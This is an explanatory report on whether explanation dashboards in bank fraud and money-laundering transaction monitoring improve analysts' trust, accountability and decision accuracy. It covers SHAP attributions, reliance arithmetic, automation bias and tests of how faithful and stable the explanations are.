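# Explainable AI dashboards for transaction monitoring: do explanations improve trust, accountability and decision accuracy?

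## How transaction monitoring works and what an explanation dashboard shows

Transaction monitoring means screening customers' payments for signs of fraud, money laundering or terrorist financing. Banks and payment firms handle too many payments for people to check, so software picks out the few that look suspicious. Each transaction or customer that the software flags for human review is called an alert. An analyst reviews the alert and can close it, block the payment or take the matter further.

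For decades, transaction monitoring software consisted of fixed rules. Many firms now add machine learning models, which learn patterns from past data and produce a risk score, a number indicating how suspicious a transaction or alert is. A rule includes the reason for an alert, such as a customer depositing more than €10,000 in cash, but a score of 0.97 doesn't show why the model produced it. Firms therefore show the analyst an explanation, meaning anything on the screen that serves as a reason for the score or recommendation. An explanation dashboard is the screen that gathers these reasons. Firms that build one usually hope that analysts will trust the system, that someone can answer for its decisions, and that there will be fewer mistakes, but a dashboard could achieve one of these without the others.

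### From payment to report

*Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Netherlands Court of Audit, uses a fictional case to illustrate a good report by a bank. In the case, a small building firm takes €50,000 out of its account in 25 cash withdrawals.

The bank first checks the withdrawals against its rules. A rule typically covers one aspect of behaviour, such as the use of cash, and applies a fixed threshold, according to the Dutch Banking Association's 2026 white paper *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) describes a European bank that ran every incoming transaction through 70 to 100 rule-based scenarios, and any match created an alert. For some of the simpler scenarios, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) then gave the alert a risk score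 from 1 to 100.

The bank tested two uses for that score. In one, the software closed the lowest-scoring alerts before any investigator saw them, and a dedicated team checked the closures. This cut the investigators' workload by about 20%. In the other, the staff who assign alerts used the score to decide which should go first, and investigators could see the score on their screens. Some banks go further and let a model raise alerts without rules. The model scores every customer in its scope, and each score above a threshold becomes an alert.

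An analyst opens the building firm's file. About €100,000 of its income came from invoices paid by other firms in the trade, which looks plausible. Another €50,000 arrived in five transfers described as parts of a loan, from a payer with no clear connection to the firm. Because the analyst cannot find an innocent reason for all the money, the alert goes to a case team, which can combine several alerts into one investigation. The bank asks the firm about the loan, but the firm cannot produce documents for it.

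The bank then reports the suspected crime to the national financial intelligence unit in a suspicious activity report. The unit analyses the report and passes on what it finds suspicious to law enforcement. Dutch banks still report "unusual" transactions, a broader category, until July 2027. The Dutch Banking Association stresses that people at Dutch banks still make the decision to file, whether a rule or a model raised the alert.

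A supervised model learns from past cases whose outcomes the bank has recorded. The Dutch Banking Association lists the outcomes that banks use: whether someone escalated the case internally, whether the bank filed a report, and whether it ended the customer relationship. The association acknowledges in its white paper that there is "no gold standard" among them. None of them establishes that laundering took place. A high score therefore means roughly that a case resembles those that earlier analysts took further. If those analysts were too suspicious of a certain kind of customer, the model will reproduce that bias, and even a correct explanation of the score will only describe it.

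### Fraud review and money-laundering review

Fraud review is faster, and its outcomes are easier to find out. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) described the process at a large online merchant. A model scored each card purchase from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved purchases scoring below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declined those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts reviewed the purchases in between, plus some that the merchant's own rules flagged.

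For each purchase, the analyst saw the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. The analyst could approve the purchase, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer. The merchant judged its analysts on speed as well as correctness because a buyer was waiting. Such reviews take seconds or minutes.

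If an analyst approves a fraudulent purchase, the cardholder usually disputes the charge, which reveals the mistake. But if the analyst blocks an honest customer's order, there is no charge to dispute, so the customer may stay in the records as a fraudster unless someone makes contact.

Unlike card fraud, money laundering has no cardholder to report it. Dutch banks look for it after the transaction has gone through, and the work takes longer. In *The state of AML compliance in 2026*, a survey by the market-research firm Liminal, 53% of respondents said an alert takes an hour or more, and a quarter said four hours or more. First-pass review can be quicker; *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes per alert in its workload estimates, but labels the number hypothetical. A full report takes much longer. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US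 banks, surveyed firms in 2024 and found an average of 21.41 hours per report, ten times the official estimate, according to *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* on the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor. Banks were arguing at the time that the government understated their burden, so the figure is probably not an underestimate.

Official investigations can take months, and Gerlings and Constantiou note that banks rarely hear the outcome, so a bank seldom learns whether it was right. Public bodies often cannot tell either. Reports from Dutch banks rose from almost 250,000 in 2020 to over 530,000 in 2024, yet the Algemene Rekenkamer could not clearly establish how many concerned laundering. It also found that the intelligence unit gave banks little feedback and that nobody had an overview of the transactions that banks investigate and then clear. In the United States,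 GAO, the audit office of Congress, has called for a consistent way to track the results of efforts against illicit finance.

Researchers studying explanations can compare a fraud analyst's decisions with what later happened, but in money laundering they usually compare decisions with another analyst's opinion.

### How many alerts are false

Most people quote a false-positive rate of about 95% for money-laundering alerts. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) gives "above 95%" as an industry estimate. The consultancy Advisense puts the range at 85–95% in *Swedish Financial Sector Struggles To Harness AI Amid Skills Shortage* (2025). Gerlings and Constantiou write 95–98% in their introduction and "over 90%" a few pages later, and credit the same earlier paper for both. Much of this repeats earlier figures, with little new measurement.

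The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* gives actual counts. The US institutions in its survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly four reports for every hundred alerts. That fits the popular figure, but the data are old and come from an industry group. The ratio also only approximates the share of alerts that proved sound, because one report can draw on several alerts.

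Other reported false-positive rates are much lower. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules (people who pass criminal money through their accounts). At the institution in that paper, the old rules had a yield of 61%, so about four alerts in ten were false. In the Liminal survey, only a quarter of banks reported a false-positive rate above 40%, which is hard to reconcile with the 95% figure unless the respondents meant something else by the term.

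People use "false positive rate" for both the share of alerts that are false and the share of legitimate transactions that the system wrongly flags. The second meaning is standard in statistics, and the two figures can differ greatly. One model in *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* caught 60% of suspicious accounts and wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate ones. In its synthetic test data, 20% of accounts were suspicious. For every 1,000 accounts, the model therefore flagged 120 of the 200 suspicious ones and 120 of the 800 legitimate ones, so half its alerts were false. If only 1% of accounts were suspicious, which is closer to real conditions, the same model would flag 6 of the 10 suspicious accounts and about 149 of the 990 legitimate ones, and 96% of its alerts would be false.

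The evidence suggests that roughly nine in ten or more alerts from rule-based money-laundering monitoring are false. "False" is used loosely here to mean that the bank closed the alert without filing a report, and nobody has shown that the customers were innocent.

### What the screen may show

The simplest element of a dashboard is the risk score, often shown with a colour or a recommended action. Many dashboards also show a feature attribution, which lists the model's inputs ("features") and how far each one moved the score up or down. The Dutch Banking Association gives a sample display for a customer with a score of 0.97, in which 80% of the score is attributed to total cash paid in over the last three months, 15% to round amounts in the last month and 3% to total cash taken out in the last month. Some banks group related inputs under one plain heading because analysts can misread an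 entry such as "standard deviation of cash deposits".

Three methods for computing attributions appear repeatedly in the research, all applied to models that are already trained. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case, and takes the attributions from the simple model. TreeInterpreter, which works on models built from decision trees, follows the case down each tree and credits each change in the prediction to the input tested at that point. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players.

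A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. For instance, the building firm would not have triggered an alert if its withdrawals had stayed under €20,000. This gives the analyst a boundary instead of a list of weights. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, also use counterfactuals as a test. Their system changes the case, for example by removing a key link to another account or narrowing the time window, and checks whether the recommendation and its stated reasons change sensibly.

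Dashboards can also show similar past cases and how analysts decided them. Reasoning from past cases is familiar, but it carries over any errors in the old decisions. A network graph shows accounts as points and payments as lines between them. This lets an analyst spot money that passes through several accounts and returns to its source, which is easy to miss in a table.

The newest element is a case summary written by a language model. The system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* turns feature attributions into a short narrative about why an account looks risky. Torres and colleagues use a more structured summary, in which the language model recommends that the analyst dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert, cites a specific piece of evidence for each main claim, lists contradicting and missing evidence separately, and proposes next steps. They require this structure because language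 models can invent an amount or a date and state it fluently. They tested the design on synthetic data, since banks rarely release real transactions.

These elements contain two kinds of claim. "Cash deposits contributed 80% of the score" is a claim about the model, while "The firm received five transfers from an unknown payer" is a claim about the customer that the analyst can look up in the account. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what made the model give its output, and technical tests are needed to establish whether common attribution methods achieve this. An explanation is checkable if the analyst can test its claims against evidence at hand. A faithful explanation can still leave the analyst nothing to check, and a case summary can describe the customer accurately but be wrong about why the model raised the alert.

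### A worked attribution

SHAP uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the model's inputs. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Banking and Financial Services* (Hanif, 2021) describes each input as a player in a game and the prediction as a payout to be divided fairly among the players. An invented model with two inputs, the payment amount and whether the payee is new, can show the arithmetic.

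| What the model has to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 10 |
| Amount only | 30 |
| New payee only | 20 |
| Amount and new payee | 60 |

The two inputs together raise the score by 50 points, from 10 to 60. How much of that belongs to the amount depends on the order in which the inputs arrive. If the amount comes first, it lifts the score from 10 to 30, a gain of 20, and the new payee then adds 30. If the new payee comes first, it adds 10, and the amount then lifts the score from 20 to 60, a gain of 40. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

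- Amount: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30
- New payee: (30 + 10) / 2 = 20

The Shapley method guarantees that the attributions sum to the 50-point rise, but the resulting bar chart can still mislead. An analyst who reads "amount: +30" might conclude that the same amount sent to a familiar payee would score 10 + 30 = 40, but its score in the table is 30. The amount alone adds 20 points, the new payee alone adds 10, and the remaining 20 appear only when both are present. The Shapley method splits this joint effect equally between the two inputs, so the chart does not show it separately.

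Real models have many more inputs. Ten inputs can be added in more than 3.6 million different orders, so SHAP relies on shortcuts and approximations. When SHAP leaves an input out, it also has to substitute something for it, usually values from other transactions, and this choice affects the result.

### Trust, reliance and accountability

Trust here means the analyst's stated belief that the system is competent, which researchers measure with questionnaires. Reliance means following the system's output when making decisions. Researchers measure it, for instance, by counting how often analysts agree with a recommendation or switch to it after first deciding otherwise. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong.

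Analysts' opinion of a system can easily differ from how much they rely on it. An analyst with forty alerts to clear before the end of a shift may follow a system they consider poor, while another may praise the system and still check everything by hand. Questionnaires are also a weak guide to performance, and a rise in reported trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's confidence in their decisions did not track their performance, and one in which explanations led users to trust biased models.

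Accountability means having to answer for a decision to a manager, supervisor, court or customer, with a record that lets them judge it. Legal requirements for that record vary. There is no standard questionnaire for accountability and log files don't capture it, so the practical way to assess it is to check whether an outsider can follow finished cases.

The Algemene Rekenkamer did something close to this with reports that Dutch banks filed in 2023, excluding those about fraud. It scored each report from 1 to 6 on checks such as whether the text made clear who was involved, why the bank had looked into the transaction and why it had reported it. The averages for five larger banks ranged from 2.7 to 4.9. Several banks often failed to explain how the transaction had come to their attention, and an explanation beside the alert might fill that gap. The auditors also found that one large bank's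 reports got worse in weeks when it filed a great many, mainly because it used standard text with no substance. Such text gives a supervisor very little to judge, and software that drafts reports could produce more of it.

### Measuring whether decisions are right

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. It sounds like the obvious measure, and when fraud is rare it is close to useless. DNB's *More fraud in payments in 2025* (2026) counts about 658,000 fraudulent bank transfers, card payments and cash withdrawals in the Netherlands in that year, worth €198 million, which the central bank describes as a small share of the total amount processed. Suppose, for round numbers, that 100 payments in 100,000 are fraudulent, and compare a system that flags nothing with one that does some work:

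| | Flags nothing | Flags 80 frauds and 1,000 legitimate payments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 98.98% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 1.0% |
| Share of alerts that are false | no alerts | 93% |

The system that catches no fraud has the higher accuracy, but its recall, the share of bad transactions caught, is zero. The useful system's false positive rate, the share of legitimate transactions it wrongly flags or blocks, measures the burden on honest customers. Recall and the false positive rate need to appear together, because a system can reach perfect recall by flagging every transaction.

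The problem is milder for the analyst than for the system as a whole, because the software has already removed most of the easy cases. Of the purchases that Amarasinghe and colleagues used, 15% were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved every one without looking would still be right 85% of the time.

In money laundering detection, recall (the share of actual cases that the system catches) is partly guesswork, because a bank cannot count the cases it missed. The Dutch Banking Association recommends that banks investigate a sample of customers whose scores fell below the alert threshold, but warns that such samples are usually small and that analysts often review them in a simplified way. It also says that precision (the share of alerts that merit investigation) is usually the only measure a bank can observe directly in daily operation.

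None of these rates reflects the money at stake. A missed fraud on a $2,000 laptop counts the same as one on a $15 phone case, and a wrongly blocked customer counts the same as a stolen laptop. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have brought in. Each wrongly approved fraud costs its value multiplied by a penalty, which covers the lost goods, bank charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. Each wrongly blocked purchase costs its value multiplied by a weight equal to the chance of losing the sale, plus the chance of losing the customer times that customer's future worth. With invented values of 3 for the penalty and 0.7 for the weight, a missed $100 fraud costs $300 and a wrongly blocked $100 order costs $70.

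The comparison should also include review time. An explanation takes time to read, and if it does not change the analyst's decisions, it may only slow the reviews. It could also speed them up, either by pointing the analyst to the right part of the file or by persuading the analyst to stop looking too early. Review time alone does not distinguish between these two cases, so a study that reports faster decisions also has to report errors.

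## Theory: how an explanation could change an analyst's decision

An explanation can affect accuracy only if it leads some analysts to decide differently. It could do this in several ways, but there are also several reasons to expect no effect or a harmful one. The building firm from the previous section, with its 25 cash withdrawals and five unexplained loan payments, illustrates most of them.

### How an explanation could help

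An explanation can direct an analyst's attention. The firm's file may contain hundreds of payments, and a busy analyst will not read them all with equal care. If the screen lists "transfers from a new payer" near the top, the analyst will probably reach the five loan payments sooner.

An explanation can give the analyst a fact they lacked. A model may use inputs that the ordinary account screen does not show, such as how a firm's use of cash compares with that of similar firms. Displaying that comparison gives the analyst new evidence, regardless of how much weight the model gave it.

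An explanation can also expose a bad reason for a score. Suppose most of the firm's score comes from an address that the bank recorded incorrectly. An analyst who sees this has grounds to discount the score. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a medical example, in which a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but the explanation highlights an area outside the lung.

Finally, an explanation can make checking the evidence faster. An analyst might need half an hour to find the five transfers and look up the payer, but only a minute if the case summary links to them. People are more likely to check the same evidence when it takes a minute. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made the mistake easy to spot.

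### Why it might add no information

Software usually computes an explanation from the data on the case and the model's prediction. If the analyst can already see both, the explanation contains nothing new. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this observation into a proof. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each combination of data goes with each outcome, and who always picks the best action. Let x be the data on the case, ŷ the prediction, z the explanation and s the truth (for instance, whether the payment is fraudulent). Because x and ŷ completely determine z:

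P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

The ideal reasoner therefore decides equally well with or without the explanation. If x includes every input to the model, the prediction does not improve the reasoner's decisions either.

Real analysts fall short of this ideal, so explanations may still help them. The proof implies that an explanation can help only if the screen leaves out something the model used or the analyst does not fully use the data on the screen. Guo and colleagues describe two people in the second situation. One understands the data only roughly, and an explanation may improve that understanding with little effort. The other understands the data but chooses erratically for lack of time. This person may use the explanation to judge whether the prediction is likely to be right, for example by comparing the listed reasons with their own sense of what matters. Someone with no idea how the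 data relate to fraud cannot make that comparison, so the explanation would have to state how likely the model is to be right.

A bank can test for this potential before it builds a dashboard. Guo and colleagues suggest collecting decisions made without explanations and estimating how much better people could have done with the same data. They applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people had already used, and none changed accuracy by more than about two percentage points.

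### Time and persuasion

Explanations also take time to read, and people may skip them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) initially assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed that this was wrong. Analysts with a queue of alerts have even more reason to skim. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems* (Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for money-laundering monitoring in which false alerts tire analysts and erode their trust, while good explanations and feedback restore it. The framework is plausible, but the paper does not test it on analysts.

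An explanation may persuade the analysts who read it even when the model is wrong. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research found that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without closely examining their accuracy or logic. This is a particular concern for case summaries written by language models.

Another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed suggests that the content of an explanation may matter little. People had to spot fake hotel reviews, and highlighting the words that most influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so most of the benefit may have come from something else, such as a greater willingness to follow the model.

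### The verification argument

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their main example, software reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and the user must decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the software or solve the maze. If the software draws the path, the user can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. The user then needs to solve only the mazes where the software failed, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the software is less accurate than the user.

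Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer without showing that the answer is right. Fok and Weld point out that a model can be wrong for a believable reason, so the explanation raises no suspicion, or right for a bad reason, so the user may reject a correct answer. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to work out the case from scratch and saves no time.

They list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation in five of these, and in all five, people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the recommendation with a confidence score was also enough to outperform both. The 21 comparisons in which people with AI did not outperform both include one from a fraud-detection study that used feature attributions.

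The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, which have definite answers. Requiring a person and an AI together to outperform either one alone is a demanding standard. A bank might be satisfied if its analysts did somewhat better with explanations than with the score alone.

Guo and colleagues dispute the argument itself. They argue that an explanation can help without verifying anything if it leads people to make better use of what they know. For example, a notice that a model is often wrong gives the analyst a reason to study the file more closely, even though it does not settle any particular case.

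### Can a feature attribution verify a fraud score?

Suppose a model gives a laptop purchase a high fraud score, and the attribution lists a new device, a large amount and a delivery address that differs from the billing address. The analyst can confirm all three from the order, but still does not know whether the purchase is fraudulent, because they would also be true of an honest customer who had just bought a new phone and was sending a laptop to a relative. The analyst also cannot check the weights, since the order does not show how much each factor contributed to the score.

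An attribution can sometimes point the analyst to useful evidence. If it lists "new device" and the customer's history shows the same device in use for a year, the analyst has found a data error that undermines the score, although the purchase could still be fraudulent for other reasons. The attribution might instead list a delivery address that appeared in several confirmed frauds, which is strong evidence, and the analyst can look up the old cases. But the address match would be just as strong as evidence if the screen showed it without any attribution.

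As with the maze, this kind of checking can be one-sided. A path that runs into a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution, and a purchase with no link to known fraud may still be fraudulent. In fraud review, the analyst can sometimes settle the matter by contacting the customer. In money-laundering review, the analyst may have no way to settle it, because the answer depends on where the money came from and what the customer intended.

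A feature attribution therefore almost never lets an analyst verify a fraud score. It can show the analyst where to look, but how much that helps depends on whether there is decisive evidence to find. Fok and Weld allow for this partial help, since they treat verification as a matter of degree and expect some benefit from anything that makes checking much easier. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design guidance, adopts their idea but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

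### Learning over time and finding faults

The best objection to the verification argument is that it covers only individual decisions. An analyst who reads hundreds of attributions may learn when the model tends to fail and may pick up new patterns from it. Fok and Weld accept both possibilities and limit their claim to advice on individual cases.

Explanations may also reveal faults that no single case would show. Suppose a bank collects 300 alerts that its analysts closed as false and finds that "round amounts" had the highest attribution in 200 of them. Many turn out to be rent payments. The bank's model team can now see which input to correct, even though the reason looked sensible in each alert.

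Guo and colleagues tested a related use, with a language model standing in for a human auditor. They gave it descriptions of patterns active inside a second model and asked whether the second model had been trained on toxic comments. Five descriptions raised the auditor's accuracy by about four percentage points, a modest gain. Results from a simulated auditor are also weak evidence about people.

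These uses require a faithful explanation. An analyst making a single decision can benefit from a link to good evidence even if the model never used it, but a team that wants to repair the model needs to know what evidence the model used. Learning also requires feedback, and money-laundering analysts get so little that they may learn only to agree with the model.

### The arithmetic of reliance

Suppose a model recommends closing or escalating each of 1,000 alerts and is right on 800. Analysts can accept or reject each recommendation, and rejecting a wrong one gives the right decision. Without explanations, they accept 90% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones.

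| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 720 | 760 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (errors caught) | 100 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 100 | 130 |
| Correct decisions | 820 | 830 |

Accuracy rises from 82% to 83%, but the analysts catch 30 fewer of the model's errors. A bank that measured only accuracy would call the dashboard a success, even though it had weakened by 30% the safeguard a supervisor might expect analysts to provide against the model.

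The change in accuracy depends on p, the share of the model's recommendations that are right. In percentage points, it is 5p − 15(1 − p), which is +1 when the model is right 80% of the time, zero at 75% and −1 at 70%. The dashboard could therefore start to lower accuracy if criminals changed their methods and the model got worse, even if its effect on analysts stayed the same.

The cost of each kind of error matters too. In this example, explanations prevent 40 wrongful rejections but add 30 wrongful acceptances. If a wrongful acceptance costs more than one and a third times as much as a wrongful rejection, the explanations leave the bank worse off overall.

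*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can measure whether they do. It separates sensitivity (how well someone tells two things apart) from the threshold (how much evidence they want before saying yes). With H as the share of right recommendations accepted, F as the share of wrong ones accepted, and Z as the function that converts a share into a position on the bell curve:

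- Sensitivity is Z(H) − Z(F), which goes from 1.28 to 1.26.
- The threshold is −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)], which goes from −0.64 to −1.02.

The explanations have left the analysts no better at telling right from wrong. They have only made them readier to say yes.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these formulas in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Recommendations with explanations lowered the amount of evidence people needed before they said the theme was there, but did not significantly change their sensitivity or accuracy. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a pattern like the one in the table when 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice. Explanations made their decisions more accurate, but also made them more likely to follow the advice whether or not it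 was right.

A procedure that catches fewer of the AI's errors can still lead to more accurate decisions. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks ties. Across ten datasets, in which the AI was right 77% of the time, the procedure was about 4 percentage points more accurate overall, even though it was about 12 points less accurate where the AI was wrong. People who received ordinary advice changed their minds too rarely, doing so only 34% of the time when the AI correctly disagreed with them.

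Fok and Weld add that it can be unfair to judge an analyst's reliance on a model by the outcome. An analyst who follows a model with a much better record than their own chooses reasonably, even when the model turns out to be wrong. They would ask whether the analyst or the model was more likely to be right, given what the analyst knew at the time. That question suits a manager or a court reviewing a single decision. Counting the model errors that analysts accept is still the simplest way to see whether a group of analysts is catching them.

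### Automation bias and cognitive fit

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's recommendation over one's own judgement, even when better information is available. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) distinguishes errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong suggestion without checking it, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. An analyst who blocks an honest customer because the screen recommends it makes an error of commission. An attribution that lists only cash withdrawals could encourage an error of omission, because the analyst may never look at the loan.

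Heavy workloads and answers that are hard to check make the bias worse, and alert review often involves both. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations are often not enough to reduce the bias. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that explanations may help people reject wrong advice while also making them trust the AI more and feel less responsible.

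The remedy may depend on the form of automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people do not look at easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. Making evidence easier to check could help with the weak form, but it would do little for an analyst who knows that the loan has no documents and still closes the alert because the score is low.

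According to cognitive fit theory, which the information-systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, people perform better when the presentation of information matches their task, because otherwise they must translate it in their heads. A bar chart of attributions suits an analyst who wants to know which inputs raised a score. An analyst tracing the loan needs to know where the money came from, and a network graph or a timeline would show that more directly.

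*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled studies of feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, and found no significant difference in their effects on performance. This result counts against the idea that one type of explanation is best for every task, but it is a weak test of cognitive fit, which predicts that the best type will vary from task to task.

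### Predictions that experiments can test

These theories predict different effects when a bank adds explanations to a risk score. To tell them apart, researchers have to report separately how often analysts accept correct outputs and how often they accept incorrect ones.

- If explanations help by supplying facts, the benefit should be largest when they show inputs that analysts cannot otherwise see, and should shrink when the full record is already on the screen.
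- If verification is what matters, links to decisive evidence should raise acceptance of right outputs and lower acceptance of wrong ones. Attributions without such evidence should do neither reliably.
- If explanations mainly persuade, acceptance of right and wrong outputs should rise together, and random explanations should work almost as well as real ones. Accuracy should then improve with a good model and fall with a poor one.
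- If explanations mainly save effort, they should reduce review time without increasing the number of errors that analysts miss.
- If analysts learn from explanations, they should still perform better after the explanations are taken away, and the effect should be stronger in fraud review, where they get more feedback.
- If cognitive fit matters, the same bar chart should help people predict the model's score more than it helps them decide whether a customer is laundering money.

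## Technical tests: do the explanations describe the model, and can an analyst check them?

Experiments with analysts are slow and expensive, but researchers can test some aspects of an explanation without them. They can change the inputs that the explanation lists and see whether the score changes, retrain the model and see whether the reasons change, or compare a written summary with the records it cites.

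*Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) cites a review which found that over 80% of papers on explainable fraud detection judged explanations by the accuracy of the model's predictions instead of testing the explanations themselves. An accurate model can have misleading explanations, so its accuracy does not help a bank decide which explanations to show analysts.

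### Removing the top reasons

Researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by replacing the inputs it names with values from other transactions. If those inputs produced the high score, the score should drop, and the size of the drop is called comprehensiveness. Researchers can also keep the named inputs and replace all the others, which should barely change the score. The drop in this second test is called sufficiency, and a lower figure is better.

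In the invented two-input model from the background section, the amount and the new payee together raised the score from 10 to 60, and the attribution ranked the amount first. Replacing the amount lowers the score to 20, removing 40 of the 50 added points (80%). Keeping the amount and replacing the payee lowers the score to 30, removing 30 points (60%). The amount looks decisive in the first test and inadequate in the second because 20 of the points appear only when both inputs are present.

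Uddin (2026), in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, ran both tests on models trained on a public set of 590,540 card transactions with 445 input columns. For frauds scored by XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, replacing the ten highest-ranked columns removed about 56% of the effect to be explained, compared with about 2% for ten random columns. The attributions clearly identified inputs that mattered to the model. But when Uddin kept only the top ten columns, about 49% of the effect disappeared, so a chart with ten bars would show an analyst the inputs behind roughly half of the effect. For three neural networks, the top ten columns accounted for even less.

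These figures depend on the replacement values. Uddin took them from random training transactions, which can create combinations no real customer would produce, and a model may respond oddly to such cases.

Researchers can also test explanations on synthetic data, where they know which transactions are laundering. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) used data with planted laundering rings to train a graph model, which learns from the network of payments between accounts. For 35 laundering transactions, they used a method called GNNExplainer to identify the other transfers that most influenced the model's output. They then measured the overlap between these transfers and the rest of the ring by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either.

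GNNExplainer's average overlap with the ring was 21.4%, compared with 10.5% for the model's attention weights, which need no extra computation, and 1.0% for random choice. About three in ten of the transfers that GNNExplainer highlighted belonged to the ring. Overlap varied widely by type of scheme. It was 4% for "stack" patterns, where most of the ring lay too many steps away for the method to reach. The researchers also set the number of highlighted transfers to match the size of the ring, which a bank would not know.

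This test measures how well the explanation matches the crime, although Shahbazi and colleagues call it a test of faithfulness. If a model flagged a ring for a poor reason, such as the currency, an explanation that accurately reported that reason would score badly. With the same explanation method, the overlap was about 11.5% for the weakest of their three graph models and 21.4% for the strongest, which suggests that the score depends partly on the quality of the model.

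### Do the reasons stay the same?

Explanations can also change when they should not. Uddin trained each model three times from different random starting points and compared the rankings of inputs using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). In a separate test, Uddin added noise to the continuous inputs, equal to 1% of each column's normal spread, and checked how much the top ten reasons before and after overlapped.

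| Model | Effect removed with the top ten inputs (frauds) | Agreement after retraining | Overlap of top ten after slight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 56% | 0.91 | 65% |
| LSTM (neural network that reads a card's payments in order) | 38% | 0.95 | Over 99% |
| Transformer (neural network that weighs a card's past payments) | 40% | 0.86 | 99% |
| Graph network | 36% | 0.83 | 99% |

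An overlap of 65% means that about two of the ten reasons changed, probably because a decision tree's output jumps at thresholds and a tiny change can push an input across one. XGBoost was the most accurate of the four models and did best in the removal test on frauds, but an analyst could still see different reasons for two nearly identical payments.

The choice of stability test can reverse the result. In an earlier version of the study, Uddin and Aziz found near-perfect stability for XGBoost (0.99) and poor stability for the LSTM (0.50), and recommended that banks rely on the tree model's explanations for regulatory documents. They had measured how much the rankings changed between samples of 200 transactions and used a different SHAP method for the LSTM. Uddin's revised study drops the conclusion that the LSTM's explanations are unstable. The earlier version also reported a perfect stability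 score of 1.00 for a graph network, but the ranking covered 64 internal quantities with no names that an analyst would recognise. Vendors that advertise stable explanations should therefore state what they varied in the test and what they ranked.

Explanations can also be repeatable when the model's decision is wrong. In an exploratory analysis, Uddin found that the LSTM's explanations were more repeatable for transactions the models had flagged, whether or not the flag was right. Among honest transactions, those the models wrongly flagged tended to have more repeatable explanations than those they correctly let through. An analyst who takes a repeatable explanation as a sign that an alert is correct could be misled.

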